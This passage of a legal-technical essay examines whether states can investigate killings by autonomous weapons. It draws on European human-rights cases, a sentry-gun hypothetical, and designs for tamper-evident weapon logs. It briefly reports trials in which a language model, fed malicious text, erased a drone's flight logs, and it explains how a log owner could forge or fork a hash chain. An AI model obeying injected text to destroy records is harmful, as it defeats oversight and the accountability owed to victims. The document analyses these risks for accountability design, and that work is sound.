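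Honesty was not a sufficient defence for the planners, who had to take the greatest care in evaluating the information before passing it on. A commander who relied on an autonomous gun might have to meet the same standard. However, the nine dissenting judges warned against judging planners with hindsight.

It may also be that nobody's belief counts. Brehm describes two cases in which the European Court ruled on automatic devices without considering what anyone believed at the moment of the explosion. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), former East German leaders challenged their convictions over deaths at the border with West Germany, where East Germany had used mines, trip-wire devices and orders to shoot. The Court objected to the devices' automatic and indiscriminate effect, and found that the force that caused the deaths had not been absolutely necessary. In *Paşa and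 Erkan Erol v. Turkey* (2006), a boy lost a leg after following his sheep into a minefield around a security post. The Court accepted that Turkey had not deliberately endangered him, but held it responsible for failing to keep him out.

These cases weaken the claim that a killing can be investigated only if a human fired the weapon. Investigators could judge the decision to install the device, and they already knew why it had exploded. A killing by a gun that distinguishes between people is harder to investigate. The state can say that it programmed the gun to fire only at real threats, and investigators then need to know why the gun treated the victim as one.

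If the Court treated such a gun like a mine, the state could lose the benefit of the honest-mistake rule. That would be reasonable, since the judges in *McCann* adopted the rule partly to avoid endangering officers and soldiers who have to act quickly. When a gun replaces guards, they are no longer in danger, and Brehm points out that this also removes one of the main justifications for killing. Other people may still be in danger, though, and Brehm leaves open the case of a closely supervised weapon that fires at a hostage-taker who is exposed for a split second.

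Brehm also describes the belief test differently from the Court, saying that the agent's belief must be *objectively* reasonable. An objective test would be easier to adapt to machines, because investigators could watch the gun's recording and ask whether a reasonable officer would have seen an imminent threat, without having to find out what anyone believed.

### A sentry gun kills a man carrying a pipe

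In a hypothetical case, the thermal camera of a sentry gun on a peacetime border detects a man at two in the morning. He is a farmer repairing a water line, and he is walking towards the fence with a metal pipe. He keeps walking after a loudspeaker warning to stop, then turns towards a guard post, and the gun kills him. The same death could occur if an operator aimed and fired from a control room, if an operator approved a target that the machine had chosen, or if the gun acted alone after an officer had switched it on at dusk.

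In all three versions, investigators can establish what physically happened in much the same way, from the body, the bullets, the pipe and perhaps the video. An operator would be another witness, but one who saw the man only on a screen, through the same camera.

An operator who aimed the gun can explain the shot by saying that the pipe looked like a rifle and that the man seemed to be turning to shoot at the guards. Investigators can check this account against the video. An operator who approved the machine's choice may say only that the screen marked the man as armed. Investigators then need to find out both why the operator approved the shot and why the machine marked the man as armed. If the operator had only a few seconds to respond, they may learn very little from the approval.

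When the gun acts alone, the explanation depends on what it recorded. An entry showing that the software classified the pipe as a rifle would reveal the basic mistake, even if nobody could explain how the software made it. Without such an entry, investigators could not tell whether the gun had reacted to the pipe, the turn or the man's failure to stop, so the engineers would not know which fault to correct. The gun might then kill someone else for the same reason.

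Investigators can find people to hold responsible in every version. If an operator aimed the gun, they would start with the operator, then look at the operator's training and orders. If an operator approved the shot, they should also ask who designed the screen and decided how long the operator had to respond. If the gun acted alone, they could question the officer who switched it on, the commander who chose its settings, the officials who accepted its test results and the manufacturer. Each may have made a small error, or none. In *Armani Da Silva*, the British government argued that in large, complex operations it can be unfair to blame the person who happens to be the last link in the chain, but no person is in that position when the gun acts alone.

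The killing could be unlawful even if the man was carrying a real rifle. Brehm draws on European Court cases about shootings in the buffer zone that divides Cyprus, which indicate that the authorities must assess in each case whether lethal force is absolutely necessary, even if the person has ignored a warning or seems to be armed. An operator who aimed the gun might still have a defence if they honestly believed that the man was about to shoot. Believing only that he was carrying a weapon would not be enough.

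The operator who only approved the shot might have the same defence as the soldiers in *McCann*, who relied on what others had told them. But suppose the software estimated a 60% chance that the man was armed and the screen displayed only the word "armed". The people who designed or approved that display would have presented a guess as a certainty, much as the soldiers' superiors did in Gibraltar. Investigators could excuse the operator's mistake and still find that the state had violated the man's right to life.

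If the gun acted alone and the video clearly shows a harmless man, investigators hardly need to know why the software fired to conclude that the killing was unjustified. The case is hardest when the video is too dark to show whether he was pointing the pipe at the guards. Investigators could still ask what a human shooter honestly believed, but for the gun they would have only its records. If those were missing too, the government would have to justify the killing without being able to explain why the gun fired.

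## The argument from investigating deaths to designing weapons

If a government cannot explain why its gun killed someone, some lawyers conclude that it should never have deployed the gun. In full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A state must be able to investigate effectively any killing by its forces that may have been unlawful.
2. Some autonomous weapons would make such an investigation impossible.
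3. A state may not defeat its own duty through its choice of means.
4. The state must therefore use only auditable weapons or have a human take each decision to kill.

The argument depends most on the premise that a state may not make itself unable to fulfil its duty to investigate, because this premise extends the duty from the aftermath of a death to the purchase of a weapon. The best precedents for it concern unidentifiable police officers, not machines. The other steps also go further than the law or the technology supports.

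### What the duty requires and what a machine would hide

The courts say that a state must investigate effectively, but they do not explicitly say that it must always be able to. In *Makaratzis v. Greece* (2004), a case about a police chase in Athens, the European Court of Human Rights held that authorities must take "the reasonable steps available to them to secure the evidence". If this means only the steps available after a death, a state whose weapon kept no records has no records to secure and has broken no duty. If it also covers steps the state could have taken when it bought the weapon, fitting a recorder may have been one of them.

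The narrower reading is more natural because the judges were discussing an investigation already under way. They also called the duty an obligation of means, and critics of the whole argument rely heavily on that description. The wider reading needs separate support, which has to come from the premise about defeating one's own duty.

The claim that some weapons would make an investigation *impossible* is too strong. In the sentry gun example, investigators still had physical evidence and people to question, and the only thing they might not be able to find out is why the gun fired.

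It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a gun that runs on deep learning software could deprive investigators of evidence they need to decide whether some killings were lawful. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) points out that nobody can currently trace and document the steps by which a deep learning system reaches a decision. Such a system learns its rules from large amounts of data, so its programmers never wrote them down.

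Evidence also goes missing when people do the shooting, sometimes by accident, as when a camera breaks. But a police force that buys an opaque weapon knows beforehand that the same evidence will be missing every time. Police in Turkey made a similar choice when they sent masked officers to a demonstration, because masks make officers harder to identify.

### Masked police in Diyarbakır

On 29 March 2006 Tarık Ataykaya, aged 22, left the joinery workshop where he worked in Diyarbakır and was caught in a violent demonstration in which he was not taking part. A tear-gas grenade struck his head and he died a few minutes later. Witnesses said masked police had been kneeling and firing towards people.

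In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ataykaya v. Turkey* (2014), the Turkish government accepted that the security forces had fired the grenade that killed Ataykaya, but said it had been unable to find out who fired it because the officers had worn balaclavas. The plastic cartridge that doctors recovered from Ataykaya's head had no marks that could link it to a particular launcher. The police first told the prosecutor that three officers had used launchers, and later that 23 had. One of these officers said that some 500 police and soldiers had used them. The police's records did not mention the death.

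The judges unanimously found that Turkey had violated the right to life, both in the killing and in the investigation of it. They held that the authorities had "deliberately created a situation of impunity" that prevented any effective investigation. They counted the decision about what officers would wear against the investigation, even though the police made that decision before anyone fired. The ruling is the best support in the case law for the premise that a state may not prevent itself from fulfilling its duty to investigate.

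The ruling is narrower than that phrase suggests. The judges expressly declined to decide whether police may generally wear balaclavas at demonstrations. They repeated a requirement from earlier cases that masked officers display a distinctive sign, such as a warrant number. Officers can then remain anonymous to the public, but investigators can find and question them if someone complains.

The masks were also only one of several failings. The police had not cooperated properly with the prosecutor, who questioned one officer more than ten months after the death and two others after about two years. Nobody had asked an expert to work out how the shooter had aimed the grenade. We therefore cannot tell whether the judges would have found a violation because of the masks alone. When they set out what Turkey had to do next, they called for stricter rules on tear gas and a new criminal investigation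 that would also cover senior officers, but did not order a change to its practice on masks.

### Helmets without names in Munich

Three years later the Court took a softer approach in *Hentschel and Stark v. Germany* (2017). Two football supporters alleged that riot police had attacked them after a match in Munich on 9 December 2007, one with a truncheon blow to the head, the other with pepper spray and a blow to the arm. The numbers on the back of the officers' helmets identified the squad but not the individual. Because neither man's life had been in danger, the case concerned the ban on inhuman treatment rather than the right to life, but the duty to investigate is much the same under both.

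Because the European Court of Human Rights could not establish beyond reasonable doubt that the police had caused the injuries, it held that the missing identification "could not – by itself – render the subsequent investigation ineffective". But the lack of identification could hamper an investigation from the outset, so the authorities had to make a particular effort to compensate for it.

The Court concluded that Germany's investigation had not sufficiently "counter-balanced" the lack of identification. The riot units had filmed the operation, but investigators received only excerpts, and the government did not clearly explain who had deleted other footage or when. The investigators interviewed around forty witnesses but not all the officers who had been in the area, and they did not look for a paramedic who had allegedly treated one of the men.

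*Hentschel and Stark* supports a weaker rule than the argument needs. A state that deploys its forces in a way that hides evidence may not have to change the deployment, as long as it investigates more thoroughly afterwards. A government could use this rule to defend an opaque weapon by promising to question everyone involved, preserve the machine and test an identical copy. But the extra effort helps only if there is other evidence to find. The Munich officer's colleagues might have seen the blow, whereas a machine's operators may not know why it fired.

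Masked officers also differ from machines in what investigators struggle to learn. Investigators may not know which masked officer fired, but they could easily identify an autonomous gun from its serial number. If the weapon is opaque, what they mainly lack is the reason it fired. The Court wants officers to display a number so that investigators can question them, and questioning is also how investigators learn why an officer fired. They cannot question a machine, even once they have identified it. If the purpose of the rule is to preserve access to an explanation, it applies at least as strongly to the machine, although on a strict view a rule about name tags has no bearing on software.

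### Rules and records before anyone fires

*Makaratzis* shows more clearly that the right to life can impose duties before any shooting. In September 1995 Christos Makaratzis drove through a red light near the American embassy in Athens, fled the police and broke through five roadblocks. Officers fired revolvers, pistols and submachine guns at the car, leaving sixteen bullet holes. Makaratzis was wounded in the arm, foot, buttock and chest, but survived.

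The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had honestly believed, for good reasons, that they needed to shoot. It still found that Greece had violated the right to life, because it had not given them an adequate legal and administrative framework. The main law on police firearms dated from the German occupation, in 1943, and officers had no clear guidelines. The Court said that "police officers should not be left in a vacuum when performing their duties". By the same reasoning, a police force would violate the right to life if it deployed an armed robot without proper rules on when it may fire.

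The Court found a second violation in the investigation. Police identified 29 of the officers involved, but others had joined the chase of their own accord and left without giving their names or handing in their guns. A bullet from Makaratzis's foot matched none of the weapons the laboratory tested. A Greek court acquitted seven officers of causing the injuries, partly because somebody else might have fired the shots. The authorities had apparently never asked for a list of the officers on duty in the area, and the Court thought they could have done more.

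These two findings rest on different duties. Greece needed better rules to protect people from reckless shooting, which comes under the duty to protect life. The European Court of Human Rights did not say that the duty to investigate required any particular rules in advance. It also warned that the duty to protect must not "impose an impossible burden on the authorities", and a government could quote this against expensive design requirements. Four of the seventeen judges wrote in a separate opinion that they could not fully accept the reasoning about the legal framework, and three others dissented in part.

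The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), the non-binding text on which Heyns relied, is a closer precedent for keeping records in advance. Under Principle 11, national rules should regulate how firearms are stored and issued, hold officers accountable for the guns and ammunition they receive, and provide for a report whenever an officer uses a firearm. Under Principle 22, governments must set up effective reporting and review, with independent authorities able to step in. The authorities responsible for review must promptly receive a detailed report of any death or serious injury.

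A firearms register helps investigators only if the police were already keeping it before the shooting. If Greece had kept a complete one and checked every gun after the chase, it might have found out who shot Makaratzis. The Basic Principles therefore show that governments already accept, at least as good practice, that police should keep records as evidence in case they later kill someone. Requiring a new type of weapon to keep a log would extend this practice.

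But the 1990 drafters assumed that an officer would do the shooting. Their text covers who held a gun and when they used it, and does not require a gun to record anything. The officer who switched on an autonomous gun could report the time and place of a killing, and perhaps the settings, but could not report why the gun fired without data from it. One could argue that a "detailed report" has to include the reason, and that the police must therefore choose weapons that can supply it. That is a sensible reading of Principle 22's purpose, but it goes beyond the wording.

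### When the state has caused the impossibility itself

A general rule of international law could support the argument. Under Article 61 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may withdraw from a treaty if the destruction of something indispensable makes the treaty impossible to perform, unless the impossibility results from the state's own breach. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 1997 to Hungary, which had abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube.

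A related rule covers force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond a state's control that prevents it from meeting an obligation. According to the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts statements of international law, a state cannot use this excuse if its own conduct caused the situation. The Commission's commentary still allows the excuse if the state contributed unwittingly and in good faith.

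The treaty rule is hard to apply to weapons without circular reasoning. It requires an earlier breach, so buying the opaque weapon would already have to be unlawful, which is what the argument is meant to prove. The rule on force majeure avoids this problem because a state's conduct can rule out the excuse without being unlawful. A government that knew its weapon kept no records could hardly claim that it did not foresee their absence.

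Both rules, however, only remove an excuse. A state needs an excuse only if it has breached a duty, and a government that made every reasonable effort to investigate a death may deny that it breached one. Even if the rule applied and made the state responsible for the failed investigation, it would not follow that the state had to give up the weapon. The general rule therefore supports only the conclusion that a government cannot defend a failed investigation by saying that the weapon it chose was opaque.

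The Court did not cite either rule in *Ataykaya*. A better foundation for the premise is the principle that states must make the protection of life "practical and effective", which the Court repeated in *Makaratzis*. The judges in *McCann* inferred the duty to investigate in a similar way, and later judges could infer a duty not to make investigations pointless in advance. They have not yet done so, and *Hentschel and Stark* suggests that they would first ask whether the state could make up for the obstacle to investigation in some other way.

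### Monitoring machines and explaining their decisions

Spagnolo derives the state's duties before a death mainly from its duty to protect life. In this account, these duties depend on how autonomous the machine is. When a person controls or supervises it, the state is responsible if it knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified individual, the test the European Court set in *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). An operator who sees that a robot is about to endanger someone must therefore stop it.

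Spagnolo argues that when nobody supervises the machine, the state must constantly monitor whether it is working correctly. One reason is that people who use armed machines may be tempted to blame technical faults for the deaths they cause, as the Holy See warned in 2016. A duty to monitor weakens that excuse, because failing to notice a fault may itself be a violation.

Spagnolo considers whether a state's duty extends to how a weapon is designed and made. In principle, a state might have to monitor a machine from its inception and work with the manufacturer to prevent a dangerous design. Spagnolo finds this too far-reaching because it would place a disproportionate burden on states in relation to arms transfers as a whole. States must, however, actively review the autonomous weapons they have.

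This doubt affects auditability, because engineers have to decide early what a system will record. But a police force can reject a gun that keeps no logs without supervising the manufacturer. It can require logs in the contract, as it would specify range or battery life, which is a much smaller burden than the one Spagnolo rejects.

The duty to monitor may be a better reason for keeping records than the duty to investigate. A police force cannot know whether its machines work unless it records what they detect and how they respond. This conclusion follows from Spagnolo's account, although Spagnolo does not draw it, and it applies even if the machine never kills anyone. But the records might not be detailed enough for an investigator. A monthly error rate can show that a gun often mistakes tools for rifles without showing what it detected on a particular night.

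Spagnolo is more pessimistic about investigating deaths caused by a fully autonomous machine. There can be no "court for robots", and critics object that commanders and programmers would usually lack the guilty mind that criminal law requires. Spagnolo thinks a government must at least properly assess the decision-making process that led to the deaths, but doubts a victim's relatives would accept an explanation made up of probabilities and algorithms.

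Spagnolo assumes that states will not adopt a ban on autonomous weapons and calls for laws that make their use transparent. These laws should be public, let people foresee what the government may do, and include safeguards against abuse. Although human rights law has no formal procedure for reviewing weapons, Spagnolo thinks these laws would need to provide for one.

Transparency may still not be enough, because a state could disclose everything in terms nobody understands. Spagnolo cites evidence given to a British parliamentary inquiry in 2017. One expert told the inquiry that some algorithms are too complex to describe in clear English, and that data can pass through so many levels of abstraction that nobody can determine the original input. Another proposed a common language in which institutions would explain automated decisions to courts and the public. Spagnolo concludes that transparency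 may satisfy the requirement of a proper legal basis but does not by itself ensure accountability.

If Spagnolo is right, an auditable weapon might still leave investigators without a usable answer. But the duty to investigate does not require an explanation that every relative can follow unaided. Few people understand a ballistics report, but an independent expert can explain one to the family. A log can also reveal a basic mistake, such as the weapon classifying a pipe as a rifle, even if it doesn't explain every calculation.

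Record-keeping also reduces privacy. Spagnolo expects police machines to collect large amounts of data about ordinary people and argues that states must regulate this strictly. The European Court has criticised Russia's surveillance laws partly because of their rules on storing and destroying intercepted data. A border gun that saved every image for a possible investigation would record everyone who walked past. A law that required such recordings would have to limit who may see them and how long the police may keep them when nothing has happened.

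### From investigation to remedy

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, takes the inference further. Under the Covenant, anyone whose rights a state has violated must have an effective remedy. Human Rights Watch cites an earlier general comment in which the UN Human Rights Committee said that failing to investigate a violation, and to prosecute where appropriate, could be a separate breach. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would leave an "accountability gap" because it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for an arbitrary killing that nobody had intended or foreseen.

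Military and police superiors can be responsible for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known about it and failed to act. Human Rights Watch thinks this rule suits machines badly, because an operator often could not predict that the system would attack unlawfully and could not punish it afterwards. Suing the manufacturer might fail too, since American law gives defence contractors broad immunity, and victims may lack the money or information to bring a case. Heyns (2017) had similarly argued that the right to life requires accountability, but that it is unclear who should answer for a robot's mistakes.

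Human Rights Watch makes a different argument from the one about investigations. It is worried mainly that the authorities could not punish anyone. Better records would not necessarily help, because investigators might fully explain a death from a log and still have nobody to prosecute. Someone who objects to the weapon because of this accountability gap would object to it even if its records were perfect.

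The right to a remedy also covers more than prosecution. Human Rights Watch notes that states may have to pay compensation and guarantee that the violation will not happen again. A government can pay compensation without finding a culprit, but it cannot credibly promise that its weapon will not repeat a mistake unless it knows what the mistake was. The duty to prevent repetition therefore supports auditable weapons more directly than the demand for punishment does.

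Human Rights Watch concludes that a new treaty should ban autonomous weapons that target people or that operate without meaningful human control. The accountability gap is only one of its reasons, which also include dignity, discrimination and privacy. It would therefore be wrong to cite the organisation as saying that the duty to investigate alone justifies a ban.

### Whether auditing and human control are the only choices

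Under the argument's conclusion, a state must either use auditable weapons or have a human decide before each killing. Neither guarantees that investigators can do their work. Humans fired all the shots in Diyarbakır and Athens, yet the authorities could not say who had hit the victims. In Munich, the police had video, but the investigators did not receive all of it. Investigators could likewise lose evidence from a weapon's log if the police could edit or delete it.

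A state could also place a separate camera or an officer near the gun, so that investigators would have evidence about the victim's behaviour even if they learned nothing from the software. That evidence might be enough to decide whether the man at the fence was threatening anyone, but it would not show engineers what to fix. The state could also limit where, when and against what kinds of target a weapon operates, which Human Rights Watch lists among the possible elements of meaningful human control. If a gun can attack only in one narrow situation, investigators already know much of the reason for any attack.

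*Hentschel and Stark* suggests another possibility, which is to compensate after the event. The police could seal the weapon immediately, hand it to an independent laboratory and run the same software under similar conditions. These tests might reproduce the error, but they would work poorly if nobody had kept the original sensor data or if the software had changed since the killing.

A government might instead offer to accept responsibility whenever it cannot explain a death. In *Ataykaya*, once it was clear that the security forces had fired the grenade, the government had to prove that the force was absolutely necessary, and it lost because it could not. The offer would make compensation easier to obtain, but it would not satisfy the duty to investigate, because the family would still not learn why their relative died. If compensation were enough, a rich state could kill people with opaque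 weapons and pay for each death.

The state can also choose not to use the weapon. In most of their work, police can protect people without an autonomous gun, by sending officers, using less-lethal equipment or waiting. This weakens the claim that requiring better design would impose an impossible burden, since a state that cannot afford an auditable weapon can do without an autonomous one.

The premises therefore support a looser requirement than the one in the conclusion. Before deploying a weapon, a state should make reasonable arrangements for independent investigators to find out what happened and why. Reliable internal records will often be the most direct way to do this, particularly if the software distinguishes between people. But a police force could meet this requirement even if its gun fired without anyone's approval.

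## Building a weapon whose decisions can be audited

The most direct way to give investigators evidence is to fit the weapon with something like an aircraft's flight recorder. In 2017 the researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed such a recorder for robots and called it an ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that it would let an investigator "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision".

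That prediction concerned a robot with a separate module for ethical reasoning, whose steps a recorder could capture one by one. A weapon that uses deep learning to recognise targets has no such readable steps. Its recorder can still show what the weapon detected and did if it captures the right data, nobody alters the data and they survive the attack.

### The ethical black box

Five years later, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) set out a draft standard for a recorder in robots that interact with people. The recorder stores time-stamped data on what the robot sensed, what it decided and how its motors moved. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot.

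This draft would leave out too much for a weapon. The robot must log the time and a checksum (a short code calculated from the data), but camera images, sensor readings, decisions and the reasons for them are optional. The draft suggests recording movements and short-range sensors every two seconds and camera images every ten, so a gun could detect, classify and shoot a man between two images. Once the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. The checksum can reveal accidental damage, but it is not cryptographic, so someone who altered a record could calculate a matching checksum. These choices may suit a museum guide robot, because few people would have a motive to falsify its log.

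In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tested a recorder in a staged accident. Volunteers played warehouse workers. One of them, wearing a powered exoskeleton, scuffled with a colleague and later collapsed while lifting a box. Other volunteers then investigated, using interviews and the log. They could be confident that the exoskeleton had lost power, because every reading had dropped to zero when the wearer collapsed. The log also showed no arm movement during the scuffle. But they could not establish whether the wearer had pushed the colleague, the most important question for assigning blame, because a fault had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the log.

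*AUDITA* (2026) presents its record as a successor to the ethical black box for groups of autonomous systems. It adds a method for working out who caused a harm and how much each contributed, though no analysis can recover data the recorder never captured.

### What the weapon should record

Suppose the sentry gun in the earlier example fired after estimating a 60% chance that the farmer with the pipe was armed. Investigators would need at least seven kinds of record.

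| Record | Investigator's question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | What was the victim doing? | Thermal video of the farmer turning towards the guard post |
| Detections and confidence scores | What did the software classify him as, and how firmly? | "Armed person", 60% |
| Rejected alternatives | Could a gentler response have worked? | A second warning, or a call to the guards |
| Model version and settings | Was this the approved software, and who set its threshold? | The gun fires at 55% or above |
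| Operator inputs | What did people see and do? | An officer switched the gun on at dusk and dismissed an alert |
| Orders and mission limits | What had the commander authorised? | Fire only within 50 metres of the fence |
| Synchronised time | In what order did things happen? | Warning at 02:13:04, shot at 02:13:07 |

The raw sensor data matter most because they let investigators judge the scene without relying on the software. If only the software's label "armed person" survives, investigators can't check whether it was wrong.

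A single confidence score is not enough either. In *Whose Decision Was It?* (Lieber Institute, 2026), which is about drone swarms, Burak Oktenli wants the record to show when the sensors disagreed, what the classification was based on, and whether it switched back and forth before settling. If the gun's software had switched between "tool" and "rifle" for three seconds, investigators would ask why the designers let it fire.

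Ordinary logs usually omit the options that a system rejected. *Brain API* (2026), which describes a control system for software agents, listed six questions that an auditor might ask after a decision. An auditor could answer two of them from a conventional log, which held one request and one verdict, and all six from a fuller record that included the other options and why the system rejected each. The test was small and its designers chose the questions, but omitting the rejected options would matter a great deal for a weapon, because lethal force is lawful only if no gentler method would work. The fuller record might also show that the weapon had no gentler method to reject. If a gun could only fire or hold fire, investigators should ask its designers why it could not call a guard.

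*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) presents software that logs the reasons for each decision as it makes it. In a simulated warehouse, a robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away and recorded a collision risk of 0.70. It also recorded that it would have slowed down instead of stopping if the worker had been at least two metres away. A similar entry for a gun would show how close it came to not firing.

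Temel reports that an independent engineer could reconstruct 98.1% of 500 simulated decisions, although the paper also counts 23 incomplete records, which would make the figure 95.4%. A bigger weakness of the measure is that a decision counts as reconstructable if the log contains the action, the alternatives and a reason, even if that reason is incorrect.

Records about people need the same detail. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) logs who approved an action, when, and the exact prompt the person saw. For a weapon, this would show whether the operator's screen displayed "60%" or just "armed". The recorder also needs all devices to share a clock. If the gun's clock and the loudspeaker's differ by five seconds, investigators cannot tell whether a warning logged three seconds before the shot came first.

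### Protecting the log from tampering

The police force or army that owns the gun may have the strongest motive to alter the gun's log. Engineers can make alterations detectable with a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short code of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same data always produce the same code, and changing a single pixel in an image produces a very different one. Nobody should be able to find different data with the same code.

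In a hash chain, the recorder feeds each code into the calculation of the next:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

The first code, h(1), depends on an agreed starting value and record 1. The second, h(2), depends on h(1) and record 2, and therefore on both records. Suppose record 3 shows that the gun gave no warning, and an officer edits it to show a warning. The edited record no longer produces h(3). If the officer changes h(3) to match, h(4) will no longer match, and so on to the end of the log.

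An officer who controls the whole log can get round this by recalculating every later code, which produces a false log with no internal contradictions. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that, for digital evidence in general, an administrator may be able to tamper with a chain on a single system.

The remedy is to send the latest code regularly to an outside body, such as a court or a police ombudsman. If the ombudsman received h(600) at ten past two, nobody can later change any of the first 600 records without producing a code that doesn't match the ombudsman's copy. Each code is only 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the weapon, so military secrecy is a poor reason to refuse.

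Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten points. The chain alone detected 90% of edits and deletions, but missed changes to the last entry because no later entry depended on it. It detected no forks, in which someone keeps two versions of the log, each internally consistent, and shows whichever suits them. The full system, which also published codes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite, detected every attack. The entries were synthetic records of software actions, but the calculation works the same way on a gun's records.

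*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) sets out two firm limits on tamper evidence. An attacker who takes over the machine can make it write anything in the log from then on. Cryptography also cannot stop anyone from deleting a log. It can reveal the deletion, but only if the machine eventually contacts a trusted one.

The recorder's hardware must therefore help protect the records too. In some of the trials in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), a language model erased a drone's flight logs after receiving malicious text with instructions to do so. *SecODD* (2026), a proposal for autonomous cyber-defence systems, requires a store that the system cannot rewrite and, for high-impact uses, recommends a one-way channel into it.

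Even a perfect chain proves only that nobody has changed its first entry since the outside body received the code, not that the entry was true. If dirt on the lens made a pipe look like a rifle, or an engineer had programmed the gun to log everyone as armed, the chain would preserve the false entry. Oktenli adds that an enemy could feed a swarm slightly distorted data for weeks while the swarm's records stayed orderly.

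A chain also cannot show that the log is complete, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. Investigators therefore need evidence from outside the system, such as footage from a separate camera or an ammunition count. If a gun has used five rounds but logged four shots, its log is incomplete.

The state might also keep an accurate log and refuse to release it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a state can hold all the evidence needed to establish its responsibility and disclose none of it at home. Bo and colleagues ask whether outside investigators would get the same logs as the army's own investigators. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry separately, so an operator can disclose three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest secret. This answers the objection that releasing part of the log would reveal all of it,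 but the operator still has to cooperate. A law would have to let the investigator, not the army, choose which entries to open.

### Storing and sending the data

Suppose the gun's sensors together produce 80 megabits (10 megabytes) of data a second. A six-hour night shift would then produce about 216 gigabytes, which an ordinary solid-state drive can hold. A month of such nights would produce about 6.5 terabytes, which is still manageable for a fixed gun with mains power and a cable to a server.

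The record of decisions is far smaller than the raw data. Temel estimates that a robot making ten decisions a second would produce 70 to 175 megabytes of these records an hour. That is at most about one gigabyte a night, or less than half a percent of the raw data.

Sending the data is harder for a weapon that moves. Over a radio link of two megabits a second, the full 216 gigabytes would take ten days. The decision record would need only about 0.4 megabits a second, and the hash codes would add almost nothing. A mobile weapon could therefore send the decision record and hash codes as it operated and keep the raw data on board.

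The weapon could overwrite raw data from uneventful hours and save only the ten minutes around each shot, which would take up six gigabytes. This would also reduce the privacy problem of constant recording. But investigators might want to know how the gun had classified other people carrying tools on earlier nights, because a series of near misses would suggest that the farmer's death was foreseeable. A sensible compromise is to keep the decision record much longer than the video.

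### Weapons that destroy their own memory

Investigators can examine a sentry gun after it fires, but a drone that explodes on its target destroys its memory. The drone may also have been out of contact for some time before the explosion, because its operators imposed radio silence to avoid detection or the enemy jammed the link. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes "last mile" modules, which let a drone complete its attack after losing contact with its operator. Such a drone may start to act by itself just when it can no longer send evidence.

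Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a reported attack near Bakhmut by ten autonomous drones that cut their own communications link before searching for targets. Ukraine has not confirmed the account. Mako warns that such weapons may leave few operator logs or video feeds, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

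Schneier and Kelsey treated how often a machine reports as a trade-off, and said it should report more often when an attacker is more likely to capture it. A drone that explodes on impact is certain to lose its onboard log, so the surviving record ends at its last successful transmission. If jamming blocks transmission from 90 seconds before impact and the drone chooses its target 20 seconds before impact, no record of that choice survives.

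Engineers could recover some of this evidence. A drone could send a short summary just before impact. Temel estimates two to five kilobytes for each decision, which is small enough for a weak link, though jamming might block even that. A hardened memory might survive the blast, but it would add weight and the enemy could capture it. Schneier and Kelsey also suggested that machines store each other's hash codes. Drones in a swarm could store each other's decision records as well as the hash codes, but at least one drone would have to return.

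*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI systems, including autonomous drones and weapons, as legal objects tied to at least one identified person or organisation. With such a register, investigators would know whom to question about a drone that had destroyed itself, but not why the drone had attacked a particular person.

The launch team can always keep the orders, software and settings at base, so investigators could find out what the commander authorised, but they would have little evidence about what the drone detected at the end of its flight. Bo and colleagues conclude that a weapon that prevents a state from tracing conduct would probably be incompatible with the law of war and should not be deployed.

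The case against using such a weapon is stronger in policing. Police rarely face military jamming or need radio silence. A drone that flew at an attacker inside a school could send video over the building's network until impact. A police force that chose an exploding drone with no working link would itself have created the gap in the evidence, without the military reasons an army might give.

### Replaying the decision

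If the data and software survive, engineers can run the software on the data again and see whether it makes the same decision. *Brain API* reproduced ten out of ten decisions from its records alone. But it only had to reapply a written rule, choosing the highest-ranked option that complied with policy. A replay of the sentry gun would also have to recreate the classification from the images, and this can fail for several reasons.

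The recorder may have compressed the video and discarded detail that the software used. The software may have been tracking the man for a minute, so a replay starting ten seconds before the shot would lack earlier information. Somebody may have updated the software since. Even with identical data and software, fast processors do many calculations at once and may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The differences are tiny, but a gun that fires at a score of 55% might have given a target 55.01% on the night and 54.99% in the laboratory.

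The recorder should save the exact input and the software's internal state just before each shot, so that engineers can replay the decision more reliably. They should run the replay on the same type of processor that the weapon used. They can then compare the new scores with the logged ones. If the scores differ, the log is better evidence of what happened, provided nobody has altered it, and the replay mainly shows how the system tends to behave.

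A perfect replay may still explain little. The gun might classify the pipe as a rifle again, with the same score, and nobody would know why. Investigators can remove the pipe from the image, shorten it or change the man's posture, then run the software again. If the score falls from 60% to 5% without the pipe, the pipe was probably decisive. The result is not conclusive, because editing the image may cause new errors.

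Engineers also use programs such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Temel objects that these programs explain single outputs and cannot reconstruct the sequence of decisions that led to an incident. Another common technique is to examine the network's attention, meaning which inputs it weighted most heavily. Temel cites research showing that these weights often don't reflect what caused the output.

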